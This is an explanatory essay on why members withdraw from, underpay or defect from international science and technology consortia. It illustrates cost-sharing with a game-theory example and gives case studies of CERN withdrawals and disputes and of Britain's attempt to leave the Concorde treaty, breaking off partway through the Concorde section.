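# Withdrawal, cost-sharing disputes and defection in international science and technology consortia

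## What is an international technology consortium, and why would a member leave one?

An international technology consortium is a project that several governments, or firms with government backing, jointly pay for and govern. Governments have formed such consortia since the early 1950s, mostly to build machines too expensive for one country to fund alone. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is among the oldest, and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, was its counterpart in the Soviet bloc. Britain and France built the supersonic airliner Concorde together, a wider European group built the Airbus airliners, and overlapping sets of European states built the Tornado and Eurofighter combat aircraft. ELDO, Europe's first joint rocket organisation, collapsed, and the European Space Agency (ESA) took over its work. Intelsat ran the first worldwide system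 of communications satellites. The United States and Russia both joined the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator that the United States began in Texas and abandoned in 1993, is a related case because the United States sought foreign partners for it and did not get them.

Every consortium must settle who pays, who controls the work and who may leave. Withdrawal is a member's formal exit from the agreement. Defection is broader and covers any failure to carry an agreed share. A member considering leaving compares its share with its outside option, which is what it could get without the consortium. This comparison is the starting point for explaining why members leave, although governments also leave for domestic political reasons that have little to do with it.

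### Why governments pool their money

A large machine costs nearly as much for one user as for several. *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, gives the example of the Gemini telescopes, one in Hawaii and one in Chile. The estimated cost was $176 million for the pair and $106 million for a single telescope. Congress had capped American spending at $88 million, too little for even one. Britain, Canada, Chile, Argentina and Brazil were paying the other half, so American astronomers could expect to use both.

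Pooling resources can reduce each member's bill but raise the total cost, because more partners mean more meetings, interfaces and duplicated effort. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no study that had measured either effect. Partners also share the risk of failure, which matters when a failed launch can destroy years of work, and an agency that pays half the cost of each project can support more fields of research at once.

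Governments also join for political reasons. Joint projects strengthen alliances and give former enemies something to work on together. They also make it harder for later governments to withdraw, and some supporters want them for that reason. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, told the US Senate in 1993 that international projects had the advantage of being "difficult to back out of".

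### Four legal forms

How difficult it is to leave depends partly on what the members signed. In a treaty organisation, such as CERN or ESA, states ratify a convention that creates a new legal body with its own council, staff and budget. The OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), a survey of big scientific facilities, says this form provides long-term stability but requires very long negotiations before anything starts.

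An intergovernmental agreement commits governments to a joint task but does not have to create an organisation to carry it out. Concorde and the International Space Station were each built under such an agreement. The OECD considers these agreements more flexible, with lighter commitments. A memorandum of understanding is lighter still, and ministries or agencies usually sign one without seeking parliamentary approval. NASA has used memoranda for many joint missions, and European defence ministries have used them for fighter aircraft. A memorandum may allow a signatory to withdraw if it loses its funding.

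In a company consortium, firms or a jointly owned company do the work, and governments support them as shareholders, lenders or customers. Airbus began this way. Some research facilities are hybrids. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is both a company under German law and the subject of an international convention. A company consortium can be stable for decades, but it is vulnerable if its largest backer runs into trouble.

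The more binding forms do seem somewhat safer. Facility managers told the OECD that strong agreements had served them better than loose ones through the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Yet no court can readily make a government fund an accelerator. Congress has refused to fund treaty obligations before, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, and the partners had few means of enforcing them. The OECD therefore advises negotiators to agree beforehand on concrete steps for specified breaches, including a partner's departure. The legal form probably affects the procedure and cost of leaving more than whether a determined government can leave.

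### Who pays, and who gets the work

CERN charges its members according to national income. CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011* based each state's share on a weighted average of its net national income over 2007 to 2009, using recent Swiss exchange rates. For 2026, Germany's share of members' contributions is 20.4 per cent, about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's is 0.17 per cent, about 2 million. A formula saves members from arguing over shares every year, but because it uses old figures, a country in recession can owe a share based on its income during a boom.

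In other consortia, members negotiate their shares. The host usually pays extra because it gets the building work, the jobs and the prestige. Germany, which hosts the European XFEL, covered 58 per cent of its construction costs. ESA combines the two methods. All its members pay for its science programme and basic technology in proportion to gross domestic product, and this mandatory part makes up about 20 per cent of their funding. The rest goes to optional programmes, where each member decides whether to join and what share to pay. A government can therefore stay out of the rocket programme without leaving the agency.

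Members can also contribute in kind, by delivering hardware or services instead of money. At ITER, in-kind contributions make up 80 to 90 per cent of the total. Governments like this because the spending stays at home and their firms learn the technology. Managers like it less because parts arrive late or do not fit, and each part needs an agreed value. The managers of the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility in Sweden, told the OECD that an in-kind share of 35 per cent was just about manageable. When a member leaves, the others can make up its cash by each paying a little more, but the machine stays incomplete until they replace any hardware the member was due to deliver, such as a magnet.

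Fair return, or *juste retour*, is the rule that a country's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the country pays. ESA measures it with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = country's share of all contracts by value ÷ country's share of all contributions

A country that pays 10 per cent and wins 8 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8, against a target of 1. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so that a government cannot leave a partner with only routine work. It also keeps separate accounts for each programme, so a surplus in one does not offset a deficit in another. Bidding firms must assemble teams with the right mix of nationalities, and ESA audits them to check where they actually do the work. CERN has a similar but simpler system. Its *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a member as "poorly balanced" when its coefficient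 for supply contracts falls below 1.

The case for fair return is that governments invest in space because the rule guarantees work for their industries. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* makes this argument and adds that nothing obvious could replace the funding. Eurospace is the trade association of the firms that receive the contracts, so it has an interest in defending the rule, but it also concedes that the rule fragments the industry and needs a large system of controls. ESA has tried a looser version for its European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies. Firms choose their partners freely, and the balance between countries is worked out afterwards. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that this arrangement is called "Fair Contribution".

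In aircraft projects the equivalent term is workshare, the part of design and production that goes to each partner's industry. For example, one country's firms may build the wings and another's the rear fuselage. Partners usually tie these shares to the number of aircraft each government says it will buy, which gives every government a reason to overstate its order.

### Five kinds of defection

Formal withdrawal is the most visible way to leave a consortium. The member gives written notice and leaves after a set period. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) covers withdrawal in one article and members that fail to meet their obligations in another. The distinction is useful because a government can do a lot of damage without giving notice.

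A member can cut its contribution. Canada reduced its share of the Gemini telescopes from 25 to 15 per cent, and uncertainty over its budget then delayed the agreement. When Ukraine asked to pay less in 2022, after the Russian invasion, CERN agreed and spread the shortfall of 500,000 francs over the member states in proportion to their shares. That cut was small and everyone accepted it, but any cut covered this way, including a large and unwelcome one, makes membership more expensive for the others.

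A member in arrears keeps the same agreed share but pays late or not at all, often while retaining its seat and influence. In projects built from in-kind contributions, a member can cancel its own part, remaining a partner on paper but no longer building its piece, as NASA did in the early 1980s with its half of a two-spacecraft mission to study the Sun. Finally, a member can build a rival, alone or with a few of the others. It may do this while still paying its dues, and the rival then gives it an alternative if it leaves.

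A list of formal withdrawals therefore undercounts the trouble in any consortium.

### When does a division of costs hold?

Suppose three states, A, B and C, each want the same machine. All three together can build it for 120, and any two can build it for 90. A has a strong industry and could build it alone for 35, while B and C would each have to spend 80.

Suppose states A, B and C can build one shared machine for 120, split equally at 40 each. A can build its own for 35, so it leaves. B and C then build one together and pay 45 each. The three states have now spent 125 on two machines, when they could have shared one for 120.

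Under the second split, A pays 30 and the others pay 45 each. The table compares what each group would spend on its own with what it pays under the two splits.

| Group | Cost on its own | Pays under 40, 40, 40 | Pays under 30, 45, 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| A and B | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| A and C | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| B and C | 90 | 80 | 90 |

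In the last column, no group pays more than it would on its own, so nobody gains by leaving. Game theorists call the set of all such divisions the core. Here, A can pay at most 35, its cost alone, and must pay at least 30, because B and C will not pay more than 90 between them. By the same reasoning, B and C must each pay at least 30. Any split of 120 within those limits is in the core.

A pays least because it can most easily leave, not because of need. The members are also arguing over a small sum, since three-way cooperation saves only 5, reducing the total cost from 125 to 120. If fair return and duplicated production lines raised the joint cost to 126, while the other two could still build for 90, A would have to pay at least 36 but would refuse to pay more than 35. The core would then be empty, meaning that no division of the cost could keep all three in.

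A formula based on income or population can produce a split outside the core, even when a core exists, because it ignores what each member could do alone. *A Practical Introduction to Cooperative Game Theory* (1981), from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, gives the example of three cities that could build a shared waterworks for $10.6 million or three separate ones for $12.2 million. Splitting the shared bill by population charges the largest city $7.1 million, and splitting it by water use charges that city $7.4 million, though it could build its own waterworks for $6.5 million.

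But crude formulas have a practical defence. Three members can form only a handful of groups, whereas the 18 Swedish municipalities that the institute's researchers studied could form 262,143, and someone would have to estimate the cost of each. The researchers merged the municipalities into six blocs to make the calculation possible, and IIASA accepted that a single simple criterion may sometimes serve better. Governments negotiating over a reactor have worse data than water engineers and good reason to bluff about their alternatives.

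If any two of the three states in the earlier example could instead build the machine on their own for 70, each pair would stay only if its members together paid no more than 70. Adding the limits for the three pairs counts each state's payment twice, so the three states together would pay at most half of 210, or 105. The machine costs 120, so however they split the cost, some pair could do better by leaving.

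With these numbers, breaking up saves money, because B and C can build together for 70 and A can build alone for 35, a total of 105 compared with 120 for the joint project. But a consortium can be well worth having and still have no division of the cost that keeps every member in it. If A also needs 80 to build alone, a pair and a member building alone would spend 150 in total. The joint project then saves 30, yet no split of the 120 is stable. If B and C leave and pay 35 each, A can offer B a new pairing in which B pays only 30. C, now facing a bill of 80, can outbid A, and the bidding can continue without end.

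### Sunk costs, exit fees and reputation

These sums apply before anyone has spent anything. If the partners are halfway through, with the original costs and an equal split, A has already paid 20 of its 40. Leaving would not recover this sunk cost, so A compares the 20 it still owes with the 35 it would need to start afresh, and stays. A loses its reason to leave as soon as it has paid more than 5. A consortium should therefore be most at risk at the beginning. The Extreme Light Infrastructure, a European laser project, fits this pattern. Several early partners withdrew before construction, and the OECD reports that the project shrank from one large facility into three smaller ones.

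Sunk costs protect a consortium from withdrawals less than they seem to. If the total bill rises from 120 to 180 when the partners have spent 60, A's third of the remaining 120 is 40, which is more than the 35 it would cost A to start again alone, so leaving is attractive again. If A has learned enough from the joint work to finish its own machine for 15, less than its remaining share of 20, it will leave even without an overrun. A new government that no longer wants the machine will compare the remaining 20 with paying nothing. Having already paid also weakens A's position if it stays, because its partners can raise its remaining bill from 20 to almost 35 before starting again would be cheaper.

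An exit fee makes leaving more expensive. At the start of the equal split, A saves 5 by leaving, so any fee above 5 gives it a reason to stay. IIASA describes a similar remedy for an empty core, in which every breakaway group faces the smallest uniform charge that makes the joint project worthwhile for all. If any pair could build for 70, that charge is 10, because a pair would then spend 80, the same as two members pay under the equal split. The charge protects a saving when the joint project is the cheapest arrangement, but if A could build alone for 35, the charge would force the three to spend 120 on what they could have had for 105.

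Few governments would accept a large fine for leaving, so agreements tend to commit members for a minimum period instead. The European Southern Observatory, which runs telescopes in Chile, requires a funding commitment of at least ten years, and ITER's members may not leave during construction. The observatory also charges new members a share of what earlier members have invested, which removes the advantage of waiting for others to take the risk.

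Leaving a consortium can damage a member's reputation, and its former partners may then exclude it from later projects. If A expects to save 20 by joining some future project, and thinks that leaving now carries a one-in-four chance of exclusion from it, the expected loss is 5, which cancels the gain from leaving. The penalty depends on whether the other members can do without the one that left. After several American cancellations in the 1980s and early 1990s, foreign officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they doubted American commitments, yet they went on seeking the United States as a partner. The United States was often the dominant partner, a member whose money or technology the project cannot easily replace, and a bad reputation may do such a member very little harm.

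## Why have so few members left CERN?

Only two states have ever left CERN, which started with 12 members in 1954 and had 23 by 2023. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1968, though Spain later rejoined. British science advisers discussed leaving in the 1980s, and an Austrian minister announced a withdrawal in 2009 that his chancellor cancelled eleven days later. Russia was never a member, and the Council's 2022 statement, reported in EPS's *CERN Council declares its intention to terminate cooperation agreements* (2022), concerned looser cooperation agreements.

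Members seem to stay in CERN mainly because none of them could do comparable physics elsewhere for the same money. A government short of cash also has easier ways to save than leaving, such as asking for a discount, paying late or ending its funding for an experiment. The treaty itself does little to prevent withdrawal, since a member can leave by giving written notice.

### What members owe and how they leave

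Contributions are based on national income, but CERN's Convention lets the Council adjust them in two ways. The Council, in which each state has one vote, can cap the percentage that any state pays towards a programme, which protects the largest economies. It can also reduce a state's share because of "special circumstances", such as a low income per head. Either decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states. Any state taking part in a programme can block changes to an existing cap.

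Article XII has allowed members to withdraw since September 1961, when the Convention had been in force for seven years. A state withdraws by writing to the President of the Council, and it doesn't have to give a reason or get anyone's consent. Its membership ends at the close of the following financial year. A government that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027, while one that waited until January 2027 would have to pay until the end of 2028.

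The rules on non-payment are lenient. A member loses its vote only when its debt exceeds its contributions for the current year and the year before. Even then, two-thirds of the members can let it keep voting if they accept that falling behind was beyond its control. Article XIII lets the same majority expel a state that fails to meet its obligations.

Article XII sets no exit fee, but CERN owes pensions and health cover to people it employed while the departing state was a member. The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners* estimates these liabilities at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance. Member states had been asking about the risk since the 1970s, and in December 2012 CERN's management gave the Council a paper on what a state owes when it withdraws. The Staff Association holds that members' contributions must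 cover all of CERN's liabilities, including these.

A departing government could dispute its share of the bill. Article XIV, which covers the dissolution of CERN, assigns any deficit to the states that are members at that time, which suggests that earlier leavers owe nothing. If a leaver did have to pay in proportion to its contribution, its share of the 10 billion would equal about eight years of dues at the 2026 level, or roughly 2 billion francs for Germany. CERN will pay these benefits over decades, so the leaver need not pay its share all at once, but it would still be a large charge for leaving.

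### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia, a founding member, struggled to pay its yearly contributions. According to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, the country warned the Council informally in May 1961 and gave formal notice on 29 September that it intended to leave at the end of the year. The Convention had come into force exactly seven years before the formal notice, so Yugoslavia seems to have left at the first opportunity.

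Spain took longer and bargained more. It joined in 1962, when its share was 4.21 per cent, or about 3 million francs a year. The Council gave it discounts of 50 per cent for 1964, 35 per cent for 1965 and 20 per cent for 1966, presumably expecting Spain to work its way up to the full amount. Instead the Spanish government asked for 35 per cent off from 1967 onwards. CERN's *Spain quits* records that the finance committee refused. The Council still allowed 20 per cent off for 1967 and again for 1968, according to lecture slides by Manuel Aguilar-Benitez, a Spanish physicist who lived through these events (*Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*, 2023).

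In the summer of 1968 Spain asked for a 50 per cent reduction in its contribution for five years and said it would otherwise leave in December. It then asked the Council to suspend its notice of withdrawal while officials in Madrid looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 they wrote that they had not found one, and the withdrawal took effect retrospectively from 31 December 1968.

Cost alone does not explain Spain's withdrawal very well, since Spain was already paying a reduced share of a modest sum. Spain had offered El Escorial, near Madrid, as the site for CERN's next large accelerator, but the site did not reach the shortlist. Aguilar-Benitez reports that this caused great annoyance but suspects the government used it as an excuse.

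Spain's withdrawal hurt Spanish physics much more than it hurt CERN. The country's nuclear research board had only just begun to train particle physicists, and its senior people left. Some of the doctoral students at CERN stayed there or moved to other laboratories. A handful remained in Madrid to analyse photographs of particle tracks, and Aguilar-Benitez credits a group at CERN with enabling them to continue. CERN lost at most about 4 per cent of its contributions and built the new accelerator elsewhere.

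Spain rejoined in 1983. The Council let it pay 30 per cent of its normal contribution at first, rising to 83 per cent over six years. Spain fell behind again in 1992 and 1993. This time, under a deal with CERN, it paid an average of 23 per cent less between 1994 and 1998 and made up the difference by 1999. It was late again in 2011 and 2012, and by November 2012 it owed 137 million francs. Aguilar-Benitez concludes that his own country "is not the most reliable partner".

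Spain was in financial difficulty on each of these occasions, but it left only once. By the 1990s it had far more to lose by leaving, because Spanish groups had helped to build three of the detectors on LEP, the accelerator that CERN opened in 1989, and the country had a national programme in particle physics. Spain fell into arrears instead of withdrawing, so those groups could keep working, and it never lost its membership over the debt.

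### Britain asks for a quarter off

A British exit would have been more serious, because Britain was one of the largest contributors. By 1985, new income figures had raised its contribution by about 15 per cent, and the pound's fall against the Swiss franc had added roughly another 15. Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council paid CERN out of its general budget, so each increase took money from other sciences.

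The research council and the government's science advisers had asked John Kendrew, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to review particle physics. His committee, which included no particle physicists, reported in June 1985. It praised CERN and advised Britain to remain a member at least until LEP was finished. It also recommended cutting British spending on particle physics by at least 25 per cent by 1991, both at CERN and at home. Kendrew thought particle physics everywhere was becoming too expensive to fund.

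Britain could not easily cut its CERN contribution alone. Either the other members would have to give one of the richer states a special discount, or CERN would have to shrink by a quarter to lower everyone's bill. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the Oxford physicist who had advised the committee, published a rebuttal the day the report appeared, arguing that the proposal amounted to shrinking CERN. A British delegate who went to the Council that month found no support for drastic cuts.

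The threat of withdrawal was also weaker than it looked. *British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN*, a contemporary account from the American Institute of Physics, pointed out that CERN would lose less money if Britain left than if every member paid 25 per cent less. If Britain paid 15 of a budget of 100, its exit would cost CERN 15 and the general cut would cost 25, so CERN would prefer to see Britain leave.

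British ministers pressed for changes at CERN but did not withdraw. In December 1985 a junior minister, George Walden, told the House of Commons that he had consulted nine of the 13 member governments and wanted "a radical review" of CERN's operations. He also said that the government had no intention of damaging the laboratory (Hansard, 1985). The pressure continued under Kenneth Baker, the next education secretary. Stevenson reported in *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* that Baker's advisers did not propose immediate withdrawal, though they warned him that they "would have no option" but to propose it later unless the contribution fell substantially.

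Britain stayed in CERN. Walden's answers suggest that ministers wanted a cheaper CERN much more than they wanted to leave it. Some physicists suspected the real aim was to frighten the Treasury into spending more on science. Asked about this, Kendrew said it might be true of the people who had commissioned his report. He said the real lesson was that the science budget was too small.

### Austria's eleven days

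On 7 May 2009 Johannes Hahn, Austria's science minister, announced that the country would leave CERN. Membership cost €16 million a year, which was about 2 per cent of CERN's budget but 70 per cent of his ministry's money for international cooperation in the natural sciences. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) reported that Hahn planned to spend the money on research grants and five other European projects, including the European Southern Observatory and the European XFEL.

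Austrian physicists started a petition at once. More than 20,000 people signed within a week, and *Hahn's False Move* (Spiegel and Ellmeier, 2009) gives a total of 32,461 after a fortnight. *The voice of Austrians at CERN*, in the CERN Bulletin, counted 16 Nobel laureates among them. The campaigners warned that particle physics in Austria would wither and that other countries would stop trusting Austria as a partner. Business was also at stake, because the Austrian insurer UNIQA provided health cover for CERN's staff. One Viennese physicist put UNIQA's yearly revenue from the contract at 2.5 times Austria's contribution, though most of that revenue presumably went on medical bills.

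On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, said that ministers from his party would vote against leaving. Leaving required a unanimous vote, so this ended the plan. Faymann was a Social Democrat, and Hahn belonged to the conservative People's Party, the Social Democrats' coalition partner. The two parties had recently quarrelled over teachers' working hours and the abolition of tuition fees, and Spiegel and Ellmeier suggest that Hahn's announcement may have been revenge. The petition probably made it easier for Faymann to overrule Hahn, but he could have blocked the exit without it.

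### Staying in CERN but dropping an experiment

Members' contributions pay for CERN's accelerators. The detectors that record the collisions belong to separate collaborations of universities and institutes, which also need money from their national funding agencies. A government can therefore pay everything it owes under the Convention and still stop funding an experiment.

Britain cancelled most of its funding for an upgrade to LHCb, one of the four large experiments on CERN's Large Hadron Collider. LHCb studies why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, awarded £49.4 million towards the upgrade, which would cost about £150 million in total. British physicists had spent about £5 million of the award when they learned by letter on 19 December 2025 that UKRI was cancelling the rest. According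 to CavMag's *Buckets, partitions, and a quiet crisis in UK fundamental physics*, the project had already passed UKRI's own process for setting priorities.

Radiation is wearing out the existing detector, which will probably stop working in 2033 without the upgrade, while the collider should run until about 2040. In Physics World's *CERN upgrade to LHCb experiment threatened by UK funding cuts*, Tim Gershon, who led the British side of the project, compared paying for the accelerator but not the experiment to "paying to heat your house but then sitting outside in the cold." He also said that the partners could not go ahead without Britain in the time available.

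The government replied that it was not leaving anything. In a letter to MPs in March 2026, the science minister wrote that Britain would remain CERN's second-largest contributor but that this "does not mean funding every project at the organisation" (Vallance, 2026). He said the upgrade had lost a competition for infrastructure money and could be entered again.

He also defended weighing the CERN subscription against grants for particle physicists and astronomers, a budget rule that makes such cuts more likely. Vallance thought this proper because the subscription is part of the cost of their research. But the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI responsible for particle physics, has an almost flat budget until 2030, and Britain cannot reduce the subscription without the CERN Council's consent. When energy prices or the exchange rate push up STFC's costs, it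 has to cut spending that no treaty protects. The falling pound caused much the same problem for the research council in 1985.

The cuts went further in July 2026. *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reported the cancellation of several large international projects. UKRI's *STFC details outcomes for future physics projects* presented the result as protecting basic research, with the science budget for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics falling by 2.7 per cent over four years. That month LHCb's leaders, Gershon and Collins (2026), told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the other countries were still committed to the upgrade, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

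William Barter, who had recently coordinated LHCb's physics programme in Britain, made the argument about reputation in August in *The Cuts to LHCb*. He accepted that UKRI was still paying in full for current operations, but doubted that anyone could rely on Britain in future if it caused the upgrade to fail. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, had previously run STFC, and his manifesto for the CERN job listed the British money for the upgrade among his achievements.

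By November, UKRI's decision to withdraw CERN funding had stood for almost eleven months. Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) reported that the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi had joined other scientists in asking the government to reverse it.

### Why members stay

The large members probably stay mainly because there is no rival laboratory. Germany pays about a fifth of the members' contributions, so it would have to spend roughly five times as much to run an equivalent laboratory alone. A group of members could share the cost but would still be duplicating an existing machine. The Superconducting Super Collider might have given them an alternative, but Congress cancelled it. Kendrew's committee had expected that if the Americans built it, European governments would want to pay less to CERN so that they could take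 part.

Whether a rival laboratory exists matters much less to a government that is ready to give up particle physics. Yugoslavia and Spain had no better accelerator to go to, and Hahn wanted to spend Austria's money on telescopes, X-ray lasers and grants. A small member's alternative to CERN is usually to spend the money on something else, which it can always do.

Paying a small share of CERN's budget does less to keep a country in than one might expect, because a sum that is minor for CERN can dominate a ministry's budget line, as it did in Austria. But a small share does make a discount cheaper for the other members. When the Council halved Spain's contribution for 1964, the others could have covered the gap by paying about 2 per cent more each. Halving Britain's contribution would have cost them much more, and other rich members would have asked for the same concession.

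A discount keeps a member in only if its government wants to stay. Spain received one every year from 1964 to 1968 and left anyway, but the 1994 deal kept it in. The 1994 terms were, if anything, less generous, because Spain had to repay what it saved. The growth of Spanish particle physics between the two discounts seems a better explanation for why Spain stayed the second time.

That suggests the explanation lies with the scientists, who had the numbers and contacts to fight withdrawal in Britain and Austria but not in Spain in 1968. They have had less success protecting money for LHCb, perhaps partly because of who takes the decision. Leaving CERN is a public act of foreign policy, and in Austria a single party in the government could veto it. The LHCb money was cut in a funding round, by letter, and the minister could truthfully say that Britain was still a member in good standing.

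Only two members have left CERN, both in its first fifteen years, so these causes are hard to separate. Yugoslavia and Spain both had trouble paying, and Spain at least had few particle physicists to object. Both also left before CERN had built most of what makes it hard to replace.

### Paying for the next collider

The Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, could make leaving more attractive again, because members have not yet put their money into it. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (October 2026) put the cost at about €16 billion and expected difficult negotiations. That is more than a decade of members' contributions at the 2023 level. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, described the scientific case as settled but the funding as unsettled, and Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build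 the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, thought construction was far from guaranteed.

If the members paid for all of it on the 2026 scale, Germany would owe more than €3 billion and Estonia about €27 million. Money from countries outside CERN, which also helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, would lower those figures.

The Convention lets reluctant members stay out of the collider without leaving CERN. The Council can approve a new programme by a two-thirds majority, and a state pays only for the programmes it joins, though it must join at least one of CERN's basic programmes. This resembles ESA's system of optional programmes. To make the commitment predictable for states that join, the Council can also set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for that period.

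If Germany stayed out and nobody replaced its money, however, every other member's share of the collider would rise by about 26 per cent.

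## Can a treaty without an exit clause hold a partner in? The case of Concorde

CERN's members can leave by giving written notice, and hardly any have. The 1962 treaty between Britain and France to build Concorde had no exit clause. Britain wanted to cancel the project within two years but stayed to the end. The missing clause mattered most in the winter of 1964–65, when government lawyers warned that France could sue for a very large sum. In the early 1970s Britain's wish to join the European Economic Community (EEC) probably did more than the treaty to keep it in the project, and by 1974 the two governments had already spent most of the money.

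### Seven short articles

The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles. The first commits Britain and France to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally. Others approve the contracts the firms had already made, call for a medium-range and a long-range version, and set up a committee of officials to supervise. No article sets a cost ceiling, names a court or explains how to leave. A minister confirmed to Parliament that the treaty had no break clause (Hansard, 1973), and another said that it had no provision for one partner to carry on alone (Hansard, 1974).

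The governments kept the technical annexes secret, but according to the French legal study *La coopération aéronautique franco-britannique* (Touscoz, 1965), the annexes included a timetable and a financing plan. Sud Aviation of France took 60 per cent of the airframe work and the British Aircraft Corporation 40 per cent. The engine work was split 60 per cent to Britain and 40 per cent to France. The treaty required equal sharing "as strictly as possible", but this proved hard to measure. The British took the phrase to mean special accounts for Concorde, while the French took it to mean whatever precision normal accounts allowed.

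### Who wanted no way out?

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) brings together Cabinet papers and the recollections of people who worked on the project. One of them, Christopher Benjamin, was private secretary to several aviation ministers and never found a Cabinet minute explaining why the treaty had no exit clause. When he asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, Thorneycroft replied that with something this big "you cannot start out on the assumption that you are going to stop".

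Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the exit clause was left out deliberately because the French had a reputation for backing out. Aubrey Jones, who as minister of supply had suggested a joint airliner to the French in 1959, was more worried about the British Treasury. He was tired of seeing it cancel aircraft projects and thought it would find a joint one harder to stop.

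The Concorde treaty does not contain a "no-cancellation" clause, although in a popular version of the story, given by FlightGlobal, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, doubted the French and insisted on one. The treaty has no provision on withdrawal, which is weaker than a ban on cancellation because general treaty law still allows a state to withdraw in some circumstances.

Britain was also in a poor position to bargain. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) traces the agreement to 1961, when the United States declined to be Britain's partner and Britain decided to apply to join the Common Market (EEC). The commitment then grew quickly. In July 1962 the draft agreement covered further studies, which the Treasury capped at £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month it also covered producing one.

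A Cabinet committee under R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, told ministers that normal expectations of an economic return could not justify Concorde. A Cabinet official remembered Butler saying "I think you will do it" and "I think you will rue it".

### Britain tries to leave

Labour won the election of October 1964 and inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit, meaning Britain was paying out much more abroad than it earned. *A treaty too far* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) describes Labour's attempt to cancel Concorde as part of the response to that crisis. The aircraft's estimated cost had roughly doubled by May. The Conservatives had discussed withdrawal in June but decided that it was not politically practicable.

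On 26 October, ten days after taking office, the new government published a statement promising to cut "prestige projects" and saying it had told France that it wished to re-examine Concorde urgently. But ministers wanted to cancel it. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, was not in the Cabinet and had heard about the decision from his chief official. He had doubts about the aircraft but thought the treaty was binding, and he tried without success to change his colleagues' minds before they sent him to Paris to explain the decision.

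Jenkins hoped the French would make counter-proposals. In November he gave his colleagues five options, including building only two prototypes, bringing in Germany and Italy, and approaching the United States together with France. But the French would not negotiate. The Press' *Concord Pact* (1964) reported that President de Gaulle wanted a written guarantee of Britain's commitment before his officials would discuss any changes. Touscoz considered this a clever response, since Britain had no legal argument for revising the treaty and so had to either honour it or openly break it.

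Trade unions in both countries also campaigned for the aircraft. On 8 December they jointly called for it to continue under the original terms. Touscoz estimated that cancellation would have put about 4,000 British technicians out of work at once and perhaps 60,000 workers eventually. He thought the unions' influence was important and possibly decisive, but he was writing in 1965, when the legal advice to ministers was still secret.

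In January 1965 a Cabinet committee considered a third, very firm French note and gave way. Jenkins told the House of Commons on 20 January that the government still had doubts about the finances but that "we stand by the treaty obligations".

The same government cancelled the P1154, the HS681 and the TSR2, three purely British military aircraft, that winter and spring. No treaty protected them, which suggests that the Concorde treaty made a difference. However, Jenkins also thought that cancelling all four aircraft within six months would have been too much for the industry, so the other cancellations may have helped save Concorde.

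### What a court might have awarded

Jenkins recalled that the law officers, the government's senior lawyers, had firmly advised that Britain would lose a case at the International Court of Justice and might have to pay about £200 million. The treaty did not mention the court, but Britain had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in general, with eight reservations (Hansard, 1965).

Denza's research on damages showed that, under the precedents, Britain would have to compensate France for any losses from the unlawful withdrawal. Suppose the two countries still had £400 million to spend, or £200 million each. If Britain left and France finished the aircraft alone, France would have to spend an extra £200 million, which it could claim from Britain. Britain would then pay as much as if it had stayed, while France got all the credit. So although the treaty set no exit fee, damages could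 cost the leaver about as much as its remaining share.

The figure of £200 million looks too high for 1964. The whole programme was then expected to cost about £300 million, so Britain's half was about £150 million. Jenkins was speaking 34 years later and may have remembered a later estimate. Denza said the figure rose with the cost of the aircraft.

In January 1968 the Cabinet had an estimate that France could win up to £200 million in damages, according to its papers in Owen. Cancelling would save about £200 million and cost £50 million in charges to British firms, a net saving of £150 million if France did not sue. If France sued and won the full £200 million, Britain would be £50 million worse off than if it had stayed. On money alone, leaving was worthwhile if the chance of paying full damages was below three in four. Some ministers wanted to leave anyway, because the savings would come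 at once and the damages probably not for three years.

Accounts differ on whether France would have sued. Handel Davies, a British official who dealt with his French counterparts at the time, had no doubt that they wanted to. Jenkins later received high-level hints, which he could not fully verify, that the third note was the last French effort and that Paris would have grudgingly accepted cancellation. M. J. Michell, who worked on Concorde at the trade department, believed from conversations many years later that French lawyers had expected to lose.

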